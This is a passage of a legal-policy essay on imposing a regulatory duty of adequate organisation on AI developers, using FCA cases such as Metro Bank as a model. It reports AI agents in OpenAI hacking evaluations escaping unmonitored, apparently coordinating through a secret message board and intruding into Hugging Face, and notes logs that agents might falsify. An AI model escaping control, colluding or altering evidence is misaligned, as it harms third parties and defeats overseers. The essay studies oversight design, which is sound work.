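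Even an experienced regulator may not prevent the same failure from recurring. Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the FCA criticised automated transaction monitoring at NatWest, HSBC, Santander and Metro Bank within three years. Metro Bank's failings ended in December 2020, so it could not have learned from the other cases. But all four banks had specialist staff and a regulator with a broad principle to enforce, which was evidently not enough to make them check their monitors properly.

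### Reasons not to look

A company that searches for its own failures creates evidence against itself. Where the law counts the reporting deadline from discovery, a company can also put off that deadline by not looking. A duty of adequate organisation weakens the incentive not to look, because failing to look is itself a breach. If a developer told the regulator that it had recorded no unauthorised connections all year, the regulator could ask how it would have detected one.

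This reply works better for basic checks than for ambitious ones. A regulator can insist that a company count its unmonitored sessions, but it will struggle to prove that the company should have paid for a large search for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. A developer worried about liability might do the count and skip the search. Whether it does both depends partly on how the regulator treats companies that report what they find.

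### The duty applied to OpenAI

No such duty applied to OpenAI or Anthropic during the two incidents. The assessment below is the author's own. It applies the FCA's standard, under which the regulator must prove a lack of reasonable care, and is based on what each company could have known at the time.

An adequately organised company would have run the monitors it already used for its coding agents on its hacking tests, which were among its most dangerous work. It would also have kept a shared incident record and required unauthorised internet access to be reported the same day to someone who could stop the agents. It would not have needed to foresee that agents in separate tests would cooperate or attack another company.

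A regulator could probably show that OpenAI breached the duty by not running monitors on its hacking evaluations. OpenAI might reply that other developers were no more careful, and Anthropic did overlook unintended internet access in its own cybersecurity tests. Common practice is relevant to what counts as reasonable, but it is a weak defence for a company that was already using the monitors on less dangerous work. The computing power the monitors need would be a better argument, though saving it on hacking evaluations would be hard to justify. If the reported messages to executives are genuine, they would establish what OpenAI knew.

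It would be harder to prove that the ignored warnings were a breach. On June 27, the responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but let the evaluation continue. Reasonable people can misjudge a single alert, so the regulator would have to show that the organisation was at fault, for example because nobody had told the responders when to stop a test, or because leaders had no way to see earlier findings about the same server. Showing this would require internal messages and alert counts that OpenAI has not published.

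Restarting the evaluations on July 7 would probably not have been a separate breach, because the agents then escaped through a previously unknown weakness. But OpenAI restarted the evaluations without monitors, so the original breach would have continued.

The regulator would not have to prove that monitors would have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. Whether they would have prevented it would matter for the size of the penalty and for any claim by Hugging Face for damages. The FCA had to show only that Metro Bank had not taken reasonable care, not that criminals had laundered money through the gap.

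### The duty applied to Anthropic

Although Anthropic's missing filters caused no known harm, a breach of the duty would be easier to prove. The company had decided that its models needed the filters, but it had neither a complete register of safeguards nor a daily reconciliation. Both are cheap and require no special knowledge of AI. Anthropic did not have to foresee that a particular software setting would turn the filters off.

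The starting date of the breach is debatable, because reasonable care does not require every safeguard to work everywhere on the first day, and a regulator might allow a few months for a new one. By February 2026, however, Anthropic had published a risk rating that relied on the filters without checking that they ran on all its platforms. It would struggle to defend the gap in coverage after that.

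Metro Bank's conduct was worse in some respects. Its coding error lasted almost three years, and its staff had warned about rejected data, while Anthropic apparently received no warning. British banks also had a specific legal duty to monitor customers, whereas Anthropic had adopted its filters voluntarily. But Metro Bank missed only about 6% of its transactions, while Anthropic's filters, which were meant to prevent a biological weapon, missed every exchange on the feedback platforms. A moderate fine and an order to count would seem about right for Anthropic.

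Both assessments depend mostly on what the companies have said about themselves. One way to guard against hindsight is to ask whether the missing control would have seemed worthwhile a month before the failure. A daily count would have seemed worthwhile at almost any company with a safety filter, and so would monitors on hacking tests. A rule against reusing a model that had trained alongside a secret message board would not have, because hardly anyone had considered that possibility.

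### Whom the duty protects and who pays

If lawmakers put the duty in company law, directors would owe it mainly to the company and could disregard any harm beyond what the company can lose. Lawmakers could avoid this by making it a public duty enforced by a regulator and stating that harm to outsiders counts in full, even if it exceeds the company's assets.

Lawmakers would still have to decide whether victims can sue for a breach. Breaching the FCA's principles does not entitle private persons to damages, although the regulator can seek restitution. This keeps the regulator in charge of a vague standard and protects firms from being sued over every imperfect control. It is less satisfactory for victims of AI accidents, who have to rely on ordinary law. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* argues that negligence and product liability still provide workable grounds for such claims.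 Lawmakers could let victims use a regulator's finding of inadequate organisation as evidence in those cases, without creating a separate right to sue.

A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, who did not run the tests. Personal liability gets managers' attention, and the FCA has used it. In *Palmer v FCA*, the regulator argued that Mr Palmer had not taken adequate steps to ensure that the firms he was responsible for had an appropriate control framework. But managers who fear for their own money may avoid written records or push responsibility down to the engineer on duty.

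A reasonable approach would make the company liable for inadequate arrangements, and a senior executive personally liable only for knowingly leaving a serious gap unfixed. On the published facts, nobody at Anthropic would be personally liable under this approach, but executives who received a written warning about missing monitors and did nothing might be.

### A short list beneath the principle

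A general duty can have specific rules under it. British banks, for example, are subject to rules on regularly assessing their controls. The FCA's guidance warns that the principles require more than such rules do, so a bank cannot defend itself merely by showing that it followed the rules.

For AI developers, the list should contain only measures that are likely to remain sensible when the technology changes. The two incidents suggest five.

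| Minimum requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A register of every place where people or agents use a model, with the safeguards required there | Feedback platforms and hacking tests that nobody had covered |
| A daily count of activity and of the share that monitors and filters checked | A safeguard that is switched off without anyone noticing |
| Logs that agents cannot alter, kept for a fixed period | Falsified or missing evidence |
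| Someone on duty at all hours who may stop any run | A correct warning that waits for a manager |
| A deadline for passing staff warnings to someone outside their team | Observations that stay with the people who made them |

None of the five items prescribes a type of monitor or a catch rate. Lawmakers could leave the list to an agency, which can amend it faster than a legislature can change a statute. Companies might treat the list as the whole duty, so the agency would have to bring at least one case against a company that had all five items and was still badly organised.

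### Who decides what is adequate

A court usually sees one failure, years later, with experts on both sides. A regulator can compare several developers at once and notice that one lacks a control all the others have. The regulator is therefore the better first judge, but companies need a way to challenge its decisions, especially under such a broad standard. Firms can challenge the FCA's decisions in a tribunal, for example. In Banque Havilland's case, the tribunal agreed that the bank had breached the FCA's principle on integrity but reduced the fine to £4 million, Mondaq reports.

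Outside auditors could do much of the testing, but if the company selects and pays them, the regulator should treat their opinion as evidence and make its own decision.

Countries may also disagree about what counts as adequate monitoring. A developer that trains its models in California and sells them in Europe could face two regulators with different standards. It would probably follow the stricter standard where the two are compatible, but it could not satisfy both if one regulator wanted complete logs of staff activity and the other restricted them for privacy reasons. Countries would find it easier to agree on the five minimum requirements than on the principle's full meaning.

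### What happens to a company that reports itself

Anthropic discovered that filters were missing and published the fact. A regulator would almost certainly not have discovered this, so a large fine would have punished the company mainly for its honesty. But complete immunity for developers that disclose failures would let a developer neglect its controls for years and escape any penalty with a well-timed confession.

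A discount for prompt reporting, which seems the natural compromise, would have to be large to make reporting cheaper than silence. Suppose an undisclosed failure carries a fine of £100 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it. Silence costs the company £10 million on average, while reporting the failure for a 50% discount costs £50 million. To make silence more expensive, the regulator would have to fine concealed failures more than £500 million or become much better at finding them. If audits and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, silence and reporting would cost the same, and a slightly larger discount would favour reporting.

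Metro Bank received its 30% discount for settling early, not for telling the FCA about the error. An AI regulator could offer a separate, larger discount to a developer that reports a failure within days, repairs it and hands over its records. The discount should not apply if senior managers had known about the failure for months.

Regulators should treat near misses more leniently, because developers will record them only if the records won't be used against them. A regulator could promise not to penalise a developer for a near miss that the developer reported and investigated. The promise would have to lapse if the same kind of near miss kept happening and the developer did nothing, because the records would then show that it had been warned.
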